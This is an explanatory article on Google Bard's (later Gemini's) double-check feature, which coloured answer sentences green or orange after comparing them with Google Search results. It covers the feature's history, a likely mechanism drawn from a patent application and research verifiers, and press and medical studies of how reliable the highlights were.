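# Google Bard's Double-Check Feature and the Checking of Chatbot Answers by Web Search

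## What the double-check button did

Double-check was a feature of Google's chatbot Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini. After Bard answered a question, the user could click a button beneath the answer to have Google Search look for web content to compare with the statements in the answer. Some statements then turned green, some turned orange and the rest stayed the same. Clicking a coloured statement showed what Search had found, usually with a link. Google introduced the feature on 19 September 2023 to help people notice hallucinations, the false or invented statements that a language model presents as fact.

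Bard had opened to the public six months earlier, on 21 March 2023, in the United States and the United Kingdom. People typed requests in ordinary language, and Bard wrote replies such as a packing list, an outline for a blog post or an explanation of quantum physics. In Google's launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) called Bard an early experiment and a direct interface to a large language model, which is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. The model was then a lightweight version of Google's LaMDA.

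### Why a fluent answer can be false

Hsiao and Collins described a language model as a prediction engine. It builds a reply one word at a time, picking each word from those likely to come next. Always picking the most likely word makes the text dull, so the designers leave some room for chance. *An overview of the Gemini app*, by the Google executives Manyika and Hsiao (last updated in July 2024), gives an example: after "peanut butter and", the word "jelly" is far more probable than "shoelace", but the model may occasionally pick "banana".

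A language model writes an answer by choosing likely words rather than looking facts up, so the answer can read smoothly even when it is false. Unlike a database, which returns the same stored record every time, a model does not retrieve the text it learned from, and it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Manyika and Hsiao gave this as an important reason why language models produce plausible answers with factual errors.

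Google's launch announcement included an example of a Bard error. When a user asked for easy houseplants, Bard gave the scientific name of the ZZ plant as *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* instead of *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. The wrong name looks plausible because it has two Latin-looking words and the first is correct, so a reader who does not already know the plant cannot find the mistake by reading more carefully. Manyika and Hsiao also mentioned a cruder error, recommending a book that does not exist.

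The software developer Simon Willison, who tried Bard on the first day, noted that it could evidently run web searches in the background but did not show what it was searching for (Willison (2023), in *21st March 2023*). Users therefore got answers drawn from mixed sources and could not see where any part came from.

Google's executives talked openly about the problem. Early in 2023 the head of Google Search, Prabhakar Raghavan, told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that this kind of AI can give a wrong answer very convincingly, which he called "hallucination", BGR reported. A misstated fact in a February demonstration of Bard had already cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, $100 billion in market value, according to Prakash (2023) in *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard*. In April Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on American television that nobody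 in the field had solved hallucination. In July Debbie Weinstein, who ran Google's British business, told the BBC that Bard was not really the place to look for specific information and that people should check its answers with the search engine. Prakash observed that Bard's home page admitted to imperfections but left this advice out.

The official remedy was for users to check Bard's answers themselves. They had to decide which sentences were doubtful, turn them into search queries, read the results and compare them with Bard's answer. The double-check button did the searching and made a first comparison.

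### From "Google it" to coloured answers

From the start, Bard had a much simpler button for this purpose, labelled "Google it". Clicking it brought up suggested queries, and Search then opened in a new browser tab. Google added more suggestions on 10 April 2023, according to its *Release Notes*, the running log of changes to Bard and Gemini. Search Engine Land's *Google Bard adds more search topics to “Google it” button* described the result as a short list of related search phrases that the user could click to continue in Google Search.

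This first button sent the user to Search without assessing the answer. The user still had to work out which of Bard's sentences the results related to. The button also did little to help with errors nobody suspected. For example, someone who followed a suggested search on easy houseplants could have read several good pages without comparing the Latin names.

The version of 19 September 2023, called "Google It v2" in the release notes, checked the answer itself. Pinsky (2023), Bard's director of product management, announced it in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*. When the user clicked the "G" icon, Bard evaluated whether web content substantiated the response. Where it could evaluate a statement, it highlighted the words, and the user could click on them to see supporting or contradicting information from Search. Axios' *Google's Bard launches fact-check features as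 AI race continues* described the check as running line by line. Jack Krawczyk, Google's product lead for Bard, told Axios that the day's update responded to feedback from many people who worried about hallucinations and many others who thought AI was impressive but had not found a use for it in their own lives.

The check took long enough to need a progress display. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry that uses the later Gemini version to illustrate a guideline for designing AI products, recorded the messages that appeared after the click: "Searching on Google", "Evaluating Gemini's statements", "Preparing results" and "Check completed". The colours then appeared with a pop-up that explained them. The new button also kept the old one's function of offering a few related searches to click, which Google's help page in May 2024 said appeared below the answer.

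The check ran only after Bard had finished its answer, so it did not affect what Bard wrote. Bard highlighted in orange any sentence that fared poorly, but did not remove or rewrite it, and the user decided what to do about it.

Search found the links after Bard had written its answer. On the feature's first day, Google cautioned in the release notes, and again in a comment to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Can Now Check Bard's Answers*, that the links are content found by Search and do not imply that those sources informed Bard's answer. A green statement with a link to an encyclopedia looks like a statement with a footnote, which gives the source from which a writer drew the claim. But the double-check link offered only corroboration, from a page that Bard might never have used.

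### What the colours meant

Google defined the colours on its help pages. The wording was the same in May 2024 as in March 2026, when it appeared on the page *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*.

| Highlight | Google's definition | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Search found content that is likely similar to the statement | Yes, though not necessarily to a source used for the answer |
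| Orange | Search found content that is likely different from the statement, or found no relevant content | Only if one is available |
| None | There is not enough information to evaluate the statement, or the statement is not meant to convey a fact | None mentioned |

Google's definition of orange covers both a statement that conflicts with what Search found and a statement about which Search found nothing. Many descriptions of the feature instead assume the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "unverified", which do not match Google's definitions, especially for orange. Under Google's definitions, orange could mark a wrong plant name when Search finds the right one, an invented book that no page mentions, or a correct detail of local history that hardly anyone has put online. Only the plant name conflicts with evidence that Search found. The user had to click to find out which case it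 was, and a missing link was sometimes the only clue.

The double-check button had no separate colour for unverified statements. It highlighted some in orange because Search found nothing relevant, and left others plain because there was not enough information to evaluate them. Google did not explain how it distinguished these two cases, and the distinction may not be sharp. The button also left text plain if it was not a factual statement, such as a greeting, an opinion or a line of a poem. A reader who took plain text to mean there was no problem would therefore sometimes have been wrong.

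Green comes closest to its popular label, "supported", but that word is still too strong. By definition, green means only that some content on the web is likely similar to the statement. The page may be wrong, or may not support every detail of the sentence.

Google encouraged the simpler reading in its publicity. Pinsky's announcement referred to "supporting or contradicting information". In March 2025 Google presented the feature on its safety site under the heading "Built-in fact checking", and two months later, in *Supercharge your creativity. Stay in control*, it told users that they could see which statements were "corroborated or contradicted on the web". These phrases omit the case in which a statement was marked orange because Search found nothing about it. Manyika and Hsiao described the feature more modestly, as one that finds content to help the user assess a response. Their description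 is the closest of these to the definitions.

### What the check skipped

According to Google's help page of May 2024, the double-check feature did not check answers that the chatbot had produced with extensions. In other answers, it skipped "certain content", such as code and tables.

On 19 September 2023 Google also launched extensions, which let Bard fetch material from Gmail, Google Docs, Drive, Maps, YouTube, Flights and Hotels. The double-check button did not colour answers that used them. Google gave no reason, but for some answers the reason is easy to guess, since a public search engine has nothing to compare with a summary of somebody's email. The exclusion also covered answers with flight times or hotel details, which a traveller would want to check. By 2026 Google had renamed extensions "apps" and kept the rule.

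Skipping tables may have mattered more in everyday use than skipping code, because chatbots tend to put figures, dates and comparisons in tables. A user who ran the check on an answer with two paragraphs and a table could get colours on the paragraphs and none on the numbers. Text without colour could therefore also mean that it had not been checked. For code, similarity to a web page would be a poor test anyway. From 20 February 2024, subscribers to the paid version, Gemini Advanced, had a better test because they could run Python code inside the chat, which Google recommended partly as a way to see whether the code worked.

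### From launch to the present

At launch the button worked only on answers in English, although Bard had been available in more than 40 languages since July. On 1 February 2024 Google extended double-check to most of the languages Bard supported. On 8 February it renamed Bard to Gemini and kept the feature.

Google changed the model that wrote the answers more often than it changed the button. It had moved Bard from LaMDA to a newer model, PaLM 2, by the time double-check launched in September. On 6 December 2023 it introduced Gemini Pro for English, and when it renamed Bard it gave paying users a larger model, 1.0 Ultra. Tests of double-check in October 2023 and the following spring therefore used answers from different models, and a change in the share of green or orange could come from the writing as easily as from the checking.

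The button also became less prominent. In 2023 it was an icon directly under the answer. By March 2026 a signed-in user had to open the "More" menu under an answer and choose "Double-check response".

Google appears to have since withdrawn the feature. By October 2026 Google's help page was titled *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, and its whole section on double-checking, including the colour definitions, was gone. The change probably came in the middle of the year. Google's help index for New Zealand still listed the article under its old title on 25 May, although regional indexes can lag behind. In August the web version of Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* still warned about invented information but no longer had the next sentence, in which Manyika and Hsiao had offered "double check" as a response to it. Google announced no removal in its 2026 release notes, at least up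 to the entry of 29 July.

Google has most likely retired the double-check feature, since it changed the help article's title and deleted the instructions. Some users may still have had the button after the instructions were gone, and in November 2026 the help index still listed the retitled article under a heading that begins with "Double-check". The current help page describes a Sources button, which appears under some answers and opens a panel of related links but does not colour the sentences.

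## How a sentence is searched for, compared and coloured

In *How Google taught AI to doubt itself*, published in his technology newsletter Platformer, Casey Newton described trying the double-check button on Bard's history of the band Radiohead. Many sentences turned green and agreed with what he already knew. One turned brown, which Google calls orange: "They have won numerous awards, including six Grammy Awards and nine Brit Awards." When he pointed at the words, he saw that Search had found contradicting information. He added that Radiohead had never won a Brit Award.

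To mark that sentence, software had to recognise that it stated facts, find pages about Radiohead's awards, compare those pages with the sentence and choose a colour. Google described this procedure only in outline. However, its researchers published a good deal about similar systems, and one of its patent applications describes a check that works much like the button.

### What Google disclosed

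Krawczyk told Gizmodo (*Google Adds Bard to Its Biggest Apps*) that Bard went "sentence by sentence" and searched Google for things that would validate its answer. He gave the same account in The Star's *'Double check'* (2023), with one search for each sentence. Hsiao, who ran Bard, told Albergotti (2023), in *Google soups up Gmail and other apps with Bard AI updates*, that the feature evaluated each sentence and checked whether anything on the internet corroborated it.

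Google's launch notes and help pages did not explain how Bard wrote its search queries, how many results it used, which model compared the results with the sentence, or how close a match had to be. The help pages did define the colours. According to the launch notes, which Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, the improvement "taps into work by Google Research and Google DeepMind", but the notes did not name that work.

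In the progress messages that Microsoft recorded, the search came before the evaluation, which suggests that a separate program evaluated the statements after Search returned its results.

### A patent application from the day before launch

Google's fullest description of such a check is in a patent application, *Large Language Model Output Entailment* (2025). In its main example, a user asks who landed on the moon first and gets an unmarked answer with a button beneath it. When the user presses the button, a sentence about Neil Armstrong's first words changes colour. Clicking the sentence opens a pop-up with a conflicting passage from a web page. The application suggests green for text that a document corroborates and orange or red for text it contradicts.

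Google filed a provisional version of the patent application on 18 September 2023, one day before the new button appeared, according to Prosecution Insights' *Large Language Model Output Entailment* (2026), a page that tracks the application through the US patent office. The inventors listed in Justia's *Patents by Inventor Tej Toor* include Zhuyun Dai, Panupong Pasupat and a "Kelvin Gu", who is almost certainly the Google researcher Kelvin Guu. All three had already worked on the research system that Gao, Dai and colleagues presented in *RARR* (2022), eleven months before the launch. RARR takes a finished text from any language model, searches the web for evidence and rewrites the parts that conflict with it. The double-check button also searched for evidence, but it did not rewrite the text.

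Google does not appear to have confirmed that Bard worked as the application describes. Patent applications also list many alternatives to cover them all. The published text comes from the full filing of September 2024, so it may include ideas Google had after the launch. Even so, the date, the inventors and the colours make the application by far the best guide to the steps the interviews left out.

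In the first round of examination, the patent office issued a non-final rejection of all the claims. The examiner objected, among other things, that a person could carry out the central steps mentally, with pen and paper. This objection has no bearing on how well the method works. Before the button existed, Google had been asking Bard's users to do much the same thing themselves.

### Choosing and splitting the sentences

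The procedure in the application first cuts the answer into fragments, either whole sentences or clauses that can stand alone. A filter then removes fragments that state no fact, such as "Good afternoon" or "Thank you". The filter can be a small model trained on labelled examples, or it can look for people, places and other known things and drop any fragment that mentions none.

The Radiohead sentence passes any such filter, but it contains three claims: that the band has won numerous awards, six Grammys and nine Brits. A check that works sentence by sentence has to give all three a single verdict. Newton corrected the Brit count and did not mention the Grammy count. The false Brit count makes the sentence false, but the colour covered the Grammy count too, so a reader could not tell from it which number was wrong.

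Google sells software developers a service called check grounding, which scores how well a piece of text is supported by up to 200 reference passages that the developer supplies. The service does no web search of its own. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* explains that each sentence counts as one claim, and that a claim the passages support only in part counts as unsupported. In one of its examples, the text reads "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The first sentence gets a citation, but the second gets none, even though Winslet was in the film. The whole text scores 0.54, which is roughly the share of its sentences that have support.

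Other systems split sentences further. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 system from Google researchers, grades long answers automatically. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it breaks an answer into individual facts and checks each one against live search results instead of a fixed reference text. It would give "six Grammy Awards" and "nine Brit Awards" separate verdicts.

Splitting can separate a fragment from the words that gave it meaning. The patent application unintentionally gives an example when it divides a short passage on George Washington into three fragments, one of which is "He was born on Feb. 22, 1732". A search for that sentence could return results about anybody born on that day. "They have won numerous awards" has the same problem even before splitting, because the band's name appears only elsewhere in the answer.

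*Grounding* (Datta, Mitchell and Taly, 2023), a Stanford lecture that a Google researcher helped teach in the autumn when the button launched, gives a worse case. A chatbot writes a telephone number for the American phone company AT&T and adds that "this number" is available day and night. Both sentences appear on real web pages, but the second page is about a different number. A program that checks the sentences one at a time finds support for both, even though together they make a false claim.

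The usual remedy for a claim that depends on its context is to rewrite it so that it makes sense alone. *DecMetrics* (2025) lists two ways to do this, either using software to work out what each pronoun refers to or having a language model add the missing context. SAFE uses a language model to make each fact self-contained and then judge whether it is relevant. Google did not disclose whether Bard had such a step.

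Splitting answers more finely also has drawbacks. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the claims that several systems extracted from answers with lists made by people. The older systems often produced claims that were too small or repeated each other, and their lists matched the human ones poorly on answers unlike those they were designed for. Each extra claim also needs evidence. Zheng and colleagues counted about 107 searches for every answer that SAFE checked. A single claim could take up to 13 calls to the language model and the search engine, including five searches. That much processing is tolerable for grading a model overnight but a lot for a user waiting for a result, which may be one reason Bard split answers only into sentences.

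### Writing the query

The simplest query is the sentence itself. The patent application allows for this and for a query that a language model writes from the sentence. *TriQua* (2026) describes an intermediate method, in which a program reduces each fact to a subject, a relation and an object, adds details such as dates, and sends the words to the search engine as one string.

RARR writes questions instead. Gao and colleagues gave PaLM, Google's large language model of the time, six worked examples, and PaLM produced questions meant to cover everything in the passage that needed evidence. One of the six examples is a passage stating that airflow switches from one nostril to the other about every 45 minutes during sleep. Its questions include whether the nose switches between nostrils and how often. When Gao and colleagues inspected 40 sets of questions by hand, more than 80% fully covered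 the passage.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether searching with questions worked better than searching with the sentence itself. On a set of factual answers, sentences did nearly as well, with a combined score of 67.8 against 68.1 for questions. But many of those answers resembled Wikipedia in style, so their sentences could easily match sentences in Wikipedia. When Gao and colleagues removed Wikipedia from the search results, the score fell to 60.3 for sentences and only to 64.3 for questions.

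A sentence used as a query tends to find pages that agree with it, which Gao and colleagues called a risk of confirmation bias. In one test, the text said that California, rather than Georgia, grows the most peaches. Searching with that sentence returned an article that repeated the claim about California. Searching with RARR's question, "Which state produces the most peaches?", returned a newer article in which South Carolina had replaced California in first place.

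The same could happen with Radiohead. A query containing "nine Brit Awards" tends to return pages that include the number nine, even if they are about other artists, while "How many Brit Awards has Radiohead won?" doesn't specify a number. Krawczyk's description of one search per sentence fits either kind of query. If Bard used its own sentences as queries, its green highlights would have been biased towards what it had already written.

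### Finding the passage

For each question, RARR takes five web pages from Google Search and slides a window of four sentences down each page. A separate model scores each window's relevance to the question, and RARR keeps the highest-scoring one.

Datta and colleagues warned that models that compare a claim with a passage may fail to process a long one, and advised retrieving several small passages. But a small passage may leave out the line needed to judge the claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a recent system, FaStFact, that uses larger pieces of a document for this reason.

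Search also works better for some subjects than for others. RARR found good evidence for statements about particular people, films and events, but did worse with general statements. It failed on "Video games require electricity", for example, because hardly anyone writes this down, and the search returned articles on related subjects instead. A check that treats missing evidence as a warning sign can therefore flag a sentence that no reader would doubt. Radiohead's awards are easier to check because many people have listed them.

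Some claims can be supported only by combining several pages. Datta and colleagues used the example of a sentence saying that a customer can change the name on an AT&T account by phone or through an online profile. If one page describes the phone call and another describes the profile, neither supports the whole sentence. The researchers suggested testing combinations of passages when every passage scores low on its own. Splitting the sentence into two claims would also work in this case.

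### Comparing the passage with the sentence

Once the system has a sentence and a passage, it has to decide how the two are related, a task researchers call natural language inference. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. In an example from Datta and colleagues, "The turtle moved" entails "one animal moved" and contradicts "no animal moved". Most passages neither entail nor contradict a given claim. "The turtle moved", for instance, is compatible with the turtle being hungry or not.

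Entailment is a stricter test than similarity. A page stating that Radiohead has received many Brit nominations is similar to the sentence about nine Brit Awards, but it does not entail that the band won any. Google's help page defined green in terms of content "likely similar" to the statement, while the patent application uses "entailment" in its title and throughout. Both may be accurate, since a trained model only estimates whether entailment holds, and "likely similar" may have been a cautious way to describe that estimate to the public.

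The application proposes two models, one that scores how far a document corroborates the fragment and another that scores how far a document contradicts it. RARR instead takes a question, works out the answers that the text and the passage each imply, and checks whether they agree. In the example about the nose, the text implies 45 minutes and an article implies about two hours, so RARR changes the text to two hours.

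Comparison goes wrong in ways that are hard to foresee. A page that lists every award would easily refute Bard's sentence about Radiohead, but the page a search finds may be less helpful. When RARR checked a passage about *In the Heat of the Night*, a police drama that ran on the American network NBC from 1988, its search found a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats. RARR classified this as disagreement and changed NBC to MeTV, which made a true statement false. A colour-coding system that made the same mistake would have marked the statement orange.

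Zheng and colleagues gave another example, the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize, but the ceremony took place in 1922, so the relevant pages contain both years and a model can easily pick the wrong one.

The comparison also cannot detect an error that many pages share. If a fan site has copied the error "nine Brit Awards", its text still entails the claim. Gao and colleagues avoided the word "fact-checking" for their own system because a source can support a claim and still be wrong. As a partial defence, the system in the patent application can score pages for quality and leave a sentence unmarked if it finds only poor ones. Hsiao told Albergotti that green meant "a good quality site" had corroborated the sentence, which suggests that Bard had such a filter. Google's written definition of green does not mention quality.

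### How well these systems work

Gao and colleagues tested RARR by asking people whether each sentence in a passage followed completely from the evidence the system had found. The passages came from PaLM and LaMDA, Bard's first model. The middle column below is closest to double-check because it covers the text before any rewriting.

| Text that RARR checked | Sentences with full support, as written | After RARR's edits |
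|---|---|---|
| PaLM's answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% |
| PaLM's step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LaMDA's replies in conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% |

Web search found complete support for roughly a third of the sentences at best. Some of the others were false, and some were true but the search had missed the evidence. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until every sentence had full support, and they needed to change only about an eighth of the text. Many of the failing sentences were therefore close to something that a source would support.

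RARR's edits were also small. Readers judged that it fully preserved the original intent of at least 90% of the passages, compared with between 6% and 40% for two older systems. One of the older systems produced better-supported text than RARR, largely by deleting sentences.

For a button that colours sentences green, the more worrying mistake is to accept a claim that the evidence does not support. Zheng and colleagues measured how often SAFE does this when it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a stronger model than the GPT-3.5 it originally used. On a set of 6,954 claims that people had labelled, SAFE accepted 66% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4.1 without search accepted 61%, so the hundred or so searches brought no improvement on this set. On a second set, search lowered the rate from 74% to 64%.

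EAVer, Zheng and colleagues' own verifier, accepted 36% of the unsupported claims on the first set and 42% on the second. It processes the whole answer together, grouping claims about the same person or thing and rating its confidence in each claim. If it is confident about a whole group, it decides without searching. Otherwise it makes one search for the group, writes a short note of the evidence and uses the note to check all the related claims. For a history of Radiohead, it could make one search for all the awards instead of one for every number. On average it made about three searches per answer.

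EAVer's confidence ratings were only a rough guide to whether its final verdicts were right. The verdicts were correct for 85% of high-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims, but only 67% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues suggested that low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, which make searches precise, whereas medium-confidence claims lead to broad queries that return many nearly relevant pages.

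EAVer, one of the better search-based verifiers of 2026, still failed to flag more than a third of unsupported claims. Bard's check was three years older and had to finish while the user waited.

### From two scores to one colour

After the comparison, the system has several scores for each sentence and has to reduce them to one verdict. Datta and colleagues combined the evidence for a sentence with the formula

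s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the support scores of the individual passages. One strong passage is then enough to support a sentence. The drawback is that weak passages add up. Ten passages that each score 0.2 give a combined score of 0.89, although none of them says much for the sentence. The patent application takes the highest score instead, which in this case would stay at 0.2.

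The application then compares support with contradiction. Let e be the highest corroboration score that any document gives the sentence and c the highest contradiction score, both between 0 and 1. The system calculates an "incorrectness" score

i = αc + (1 − α)(1 − e)

where α is a weight that the designers set from experience. A sentence looks more incorrect if a page contradicts it, and also if no page supports it.

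If i is above 0.75, the system checks c. A c above 0.9 means that a document contradicts the sentence, and the sentence turns red or orange. A lower c means "no relevant content found", and the sentence turns grey or stays plain. If i is below 0.75, the system checks e instead. The sentence turns green or blue if e is above 0.9 and otherwise stays plain. The application gives these thresholds only as a demonstration.

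Bard differed in one respect, because Google's definition of orange also covered sentences for which Search had found nothing relevant. With that change, the rule becomes the following reconstruction of Bard's colours:

- orange if i is above 0.75
- green if i is 0.75 or less and e is above 0.9
- no colour in all other cases

The next table applies this rule to the Radiohead sentence. All the scores are invented, and so is the weight, α = 0.2.

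| What Search might find | e | c | i | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full list of the band's awards, with no Brits | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Orange |
| Concert reviews that do not mention awards | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.78 | Orange |
| A biography that mentions "many awards" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.52 | None |
| The full list, and a fan page with the same wrong numbers | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.24 | Green |

In the first row, which is the case Newton saw, i is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.90, or 0.91. The support score is low even if the page confirms the six Grammys, because a page entails a sentence only if it entails every claim in it. Contradicting one claim is enough to contradict the whole sentence.

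The second row is also orange, for lack of evidence. The third row may explain how Google separated "no relevant content" (orange) from "not enough information" (plain), which under this rule differ in the amount of support. With no contradiction, a sentence turns orange if e is below about 0.06 and stays plain if e is between 0.06 and 0.9. A somewhat relevant page would therefore be enough to remove the orange.

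The last row shows a weakness in the rule. One page flatly contradicts the sentence, yet the sentence turns green because another page supports it. A larger α would give contradiction more weight, and with these scores the sentence would turn orange once α passed about 0.78. But when Search finds nothing, e and c are both zero and i equals 1 − α, so the sentence turns orange only if α is below 0.25. No single value of α turns both sentences orange. If Bard used anything like this formula with thresholds near these, its designers had to choose between warning about disputed sentences and warning about sentences with no evidence, and Google's definition of orange shows that they wanted the second.

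### Why orange has two meanings

Google's own people described orange in different ways. The Google help page said it covered both contradiction and missing evidence. Hsiao mentioned only missing evidence, telling Albergotti that orange meant Google had found nothing to corroborate the sentence, so it "may or may not be true". Krawczyk stressed contradiction when he told Newton that Google might have created the first language model that "admits it has made a mistake". Newton told his readers that orange meant Bard did not know where its information came from, although the button did not test provenance.

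Hsiao's version has the advantage of covering both cases, since a sentence that the evidence contradicts also lacks corroboration, at least in the pages that contradict it. But it understates the first case. Somebody who had read only her definition would have treated the Radiohead sentence as unconfirmed, when Search had found that it was wrong.

The pop-up did separate the two cases. The Star reported that for some sentences it read "Google Search didn't find relevant content" and advised further research, while for others it linked to sources that directly refuted Bard. Since the software already distinguished the two, Google could have used a third colour, such as the neutral grey that the patent application provides for text with no relevant content.

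Google did not explain why it used orange both for sentences that search results contradicted and for sentences with no relevant results. One plausible reason is that web pages rarely contradict invented facts. No page will say that an invented book doesn't exist, for example, so a search will just find nothing about it. If orange marked only contradictions, the feature would miss many of the hallucinations Google built it to catch. The advice to the user is also the same in both cases, which is to look further before relying on the sentence.

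The drawback is that orange also marks true statements that Search failed to support. Datta and colleagues described the same problem for any check of this kind: when it finds no support for a claim, either the claim is unfounded or the system has missed the right passage, and the score alone does not show which. They proposed searching again, or asking the model the same question several times to see whether it repeats the claim. In their account, claims that the model repeats are usually well founded, but many true claims also fail this test. Bard did neither automatically, so users had to run the second search by hand.

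### Advice about swordfish

All of these steps assume that a sentence is either true or false. In Krawczyk's favourite example of the feature, he asked Bard how to get the smell of swordfish out of his house after cooking it, which doesn't fit that assumption.

Krawczyk told the story to two reporters, and their versions differ. In Gizmodo's interview, Bard suggested washing his pet more often. The double-check feature then indicated that this was wrong because, according to web results, too much washing strips the natural oils from a pet's skin. In Newton's account, Bard recommended cleaning the kitchen thoroughly, and the check showed that this would not solve the problem but that bowls of baking soda around the house might. Bard may have given both suggestions in one answer. Gizmodo printed Krawczyk's own words, in an edited interview, while Newton retold the story, so the evidence for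 the pet-washing version is slightly better.

"Wash your pet more frequently" is an instruction, so no passage can entail or contradict it. A program can only compare the page with some claim behind the advice, such as that a cleaner pet would make the house smell less of fish, or that frequent washing does a pet no harm. The page Krawczyk found contradicts the second claim but doesn't address the first, which was the one he had asked about. He conceded to Gizmodo that there was not "necessarily a right or wrong answer" and that the case needed nuance and context.

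The kitchen version is closer to a factual question, because someone could test whether cleaning removes the smell, though the result would depend on the kitchen, the fish and how thorough the cleaning was. A web page that recommends baking soda does not contradict one that recommends soap, and both may be right.

Google's definitions left text plain if it was not meant to convey a fact, so the advice about the pet should probably have had no colour. This rule is hard for a filter to apply because advice is full of words that look factual. Gao and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty with opinions. "Frozen is a scary movie" and "I got scared watching Frozen" express much the same feeling, but the first is a general claim that others can dispute, while the second reports something for which the speaker is the only source. People often ask chatbots for advice and opinions, and the useful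 part of the check is then the linked page, which Krawczyk could read and compare with the smell in his house.

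## How reliable the highlights proved

Precision and recall measure how well the orange highlight worked as a warning. Precision is the share of orange statements that are false. When it is low, users spend time checking statements that are correct. Recall is the share of false statements that are highlighted orange. When it is low, most errors are in green or unhighlighted text, which users have no particular reason to check.

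Working out either number requires grading many statements against a reliable source. The journalists who tried the button in September 2023 did not attempt this, since they were reviewing it within days of its launch. Few researchers seem to have done it since, and the two groups that came closest both tested Gemini in the summer of 2024. Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, graded whether highlighted statements about cancer drugs were true. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, graded whether the pages behind green highlights supported the sentences.

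### What the reviewers of 2023 saw

Casey Newton's Radiohead question in Platformer is the best documented of the press trials, because he knew the band well enough to judge the result. As far as he could tell, the highlights in both colours were right. The trial covered only one answer about a famous band, and he did not say how many sentences were green. He would also have missed any mistake that he believed himself. He thought users would still often have to open the links to make sure Bard had interpreted the search results correctly.

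Krawczyk's swordfish example is the only other trial whose question and result were both published. It is weaker evidence because Krawczyk, Google's product lead, chose the question himself, and it had no definite answer.

Other reviewers described the colours without assessing their accuracy. Spyscape's *Barder Than You Think* was the most enthusiastic. Its testers ran the check on Bard's longest replies and found that it took three to five seconds for 750 words of dense factual text, usually less time than Bard had taken to write them. They routinely checked all three drafts of a reply before reading any of them, partly because the colours picked out the main facts in long-winded text. The review compared the feature to a lie detector but gave no example of a false statement it had caught.

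VentureBeat's *Google Bard fails to deliver on its promise even after latest updates* was based on a week of use and dozens of prompts similar to those in Google's advertising. The reviewer disliked almost everything about Bard and called the check its only redeeming feature, but said it exposed how unreliable Bard was. That conclusion holds only if the highlighted text was false, and the review gave no example where it was.

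Wolber (2023) wrote more cautiously in *Google Bard Gets Expanded Search and Share Features* that a green sentence "may be more likely to be accurate" than an orange one, and that users still needed their own knowledge and judgement. He also called the colours "confidence indicators", and The Star said green marked the parts Bard was very sure about. Both descriptions are misleading, since the colours came from a comparison with search results and did not measure the model's confidence.

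The longest trial was by Suzanne Kantra, editor-in-chief of the consumer technology site Techlicious, who had used Bard for months by December 2023. According to Harper (2023), in *How to Easily Fact-Check Google Bard Responses*, Kantra found most of its answers accurate but had also seen it invent information and links to support it. The links in double-check came from Google Search, so the invented ones were most likely part of Bard's own text. Harper did not say what colour those passages turned, which would have been the most useful detail.

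### Errors where the button was missing

The most striking errors that reviewers reported that month came from Bard's extensions, for which Google did not offer the check. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, tried the Gmail extension on launch day, and Jordan News reprinted his column. He asked Bard to analyse all his email and name his biggest psychological issues. Bard answered that he worried about the future and cited an email in which he had supposedly said he was afraid of failing.

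Roose did not remember writing this and asked when he had said it. Bard then produced the text of a message Roose had never sent, a few lines about a book on Elon Musk. A link below the answer led to a newsletter in his inbox that reviewed a book about Musk, but the review did not contain the quotation.

Other reviewers had similar trouble. Newton asked for his oldest email from a friend he had corresponded with for 20 years, and Bard showed him one from 2021. VentureBeat's reviewer asked for the best flight deals from San Francisco to Los Angeles and received a draft email explaining how to search for flights by hand. Spyscape's testers found that Bard added invented items whenever it handled a list of files, though they had not caught the flight and hotel extensions inventing anything. Bard did correctly identify Wolber's three largest emails. In *Cooking Up*, Das (2023) concluded from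 Roose's test that Google might have rushed the Gmail integration.

None of this shows that the coloured highlights were unreliable, because the reviewers could not run the check on these answers. The check probably would not have helped them anyway, because Google Search cannot search private inboxes. It would have found nothing relevant to either Roose's invented email or a real one, so both could have turned orange under Google's definitions. Krawczyk told Roose that trial and error was still necessary.

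### Graded highlights on cancer drugs

Sametinger and colleagues in Erlangen, Germany, studied how well chatbots inform patients who take cancer drugs by mouth, often without much supervision. They chose 20 drugs from ten classes, taking one of the most prescribed and one of the most recently approved in each class. In June 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini, which then ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, four questions about each drug, covering precautions, storage, side effects, and interactions with food or other drugs. They asked every question three times, each in a new chat. Gemini refused to answer nine times, and the researchers ran double-check on all 231 of its remaining answers.

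Researchers graded the highlights against fact sheets that an advice centre at Erlangen's university hospital uses in its daily work. A medical student rated each statement as true, partially true or false, and a pharmacist and a physician reviewed the ratings. The researchers could grade a highlight only if the fact sheet covered the same point.

| Highlight | Total | Graded | True | Partially true | False |
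|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1,842 | 985 | 981 | 0 | 4 |
| Orange | 305 | 185 | 185 | 0 | 0 |

Double-check highlighted all four errors in green and 185 of the 1,166 true statements (16%) in orange. As a marker of errors, orange therefore had zero precision and zero recall. A patient who distrusted the orange statements would have doubted only correct information.

Of the graded statements highlighted in green, 99.6% were true, compared with 99.7% of all graded statements. A patient who ignored the colours and believed everything would therefore have been right about as often as one who believed only the green text.

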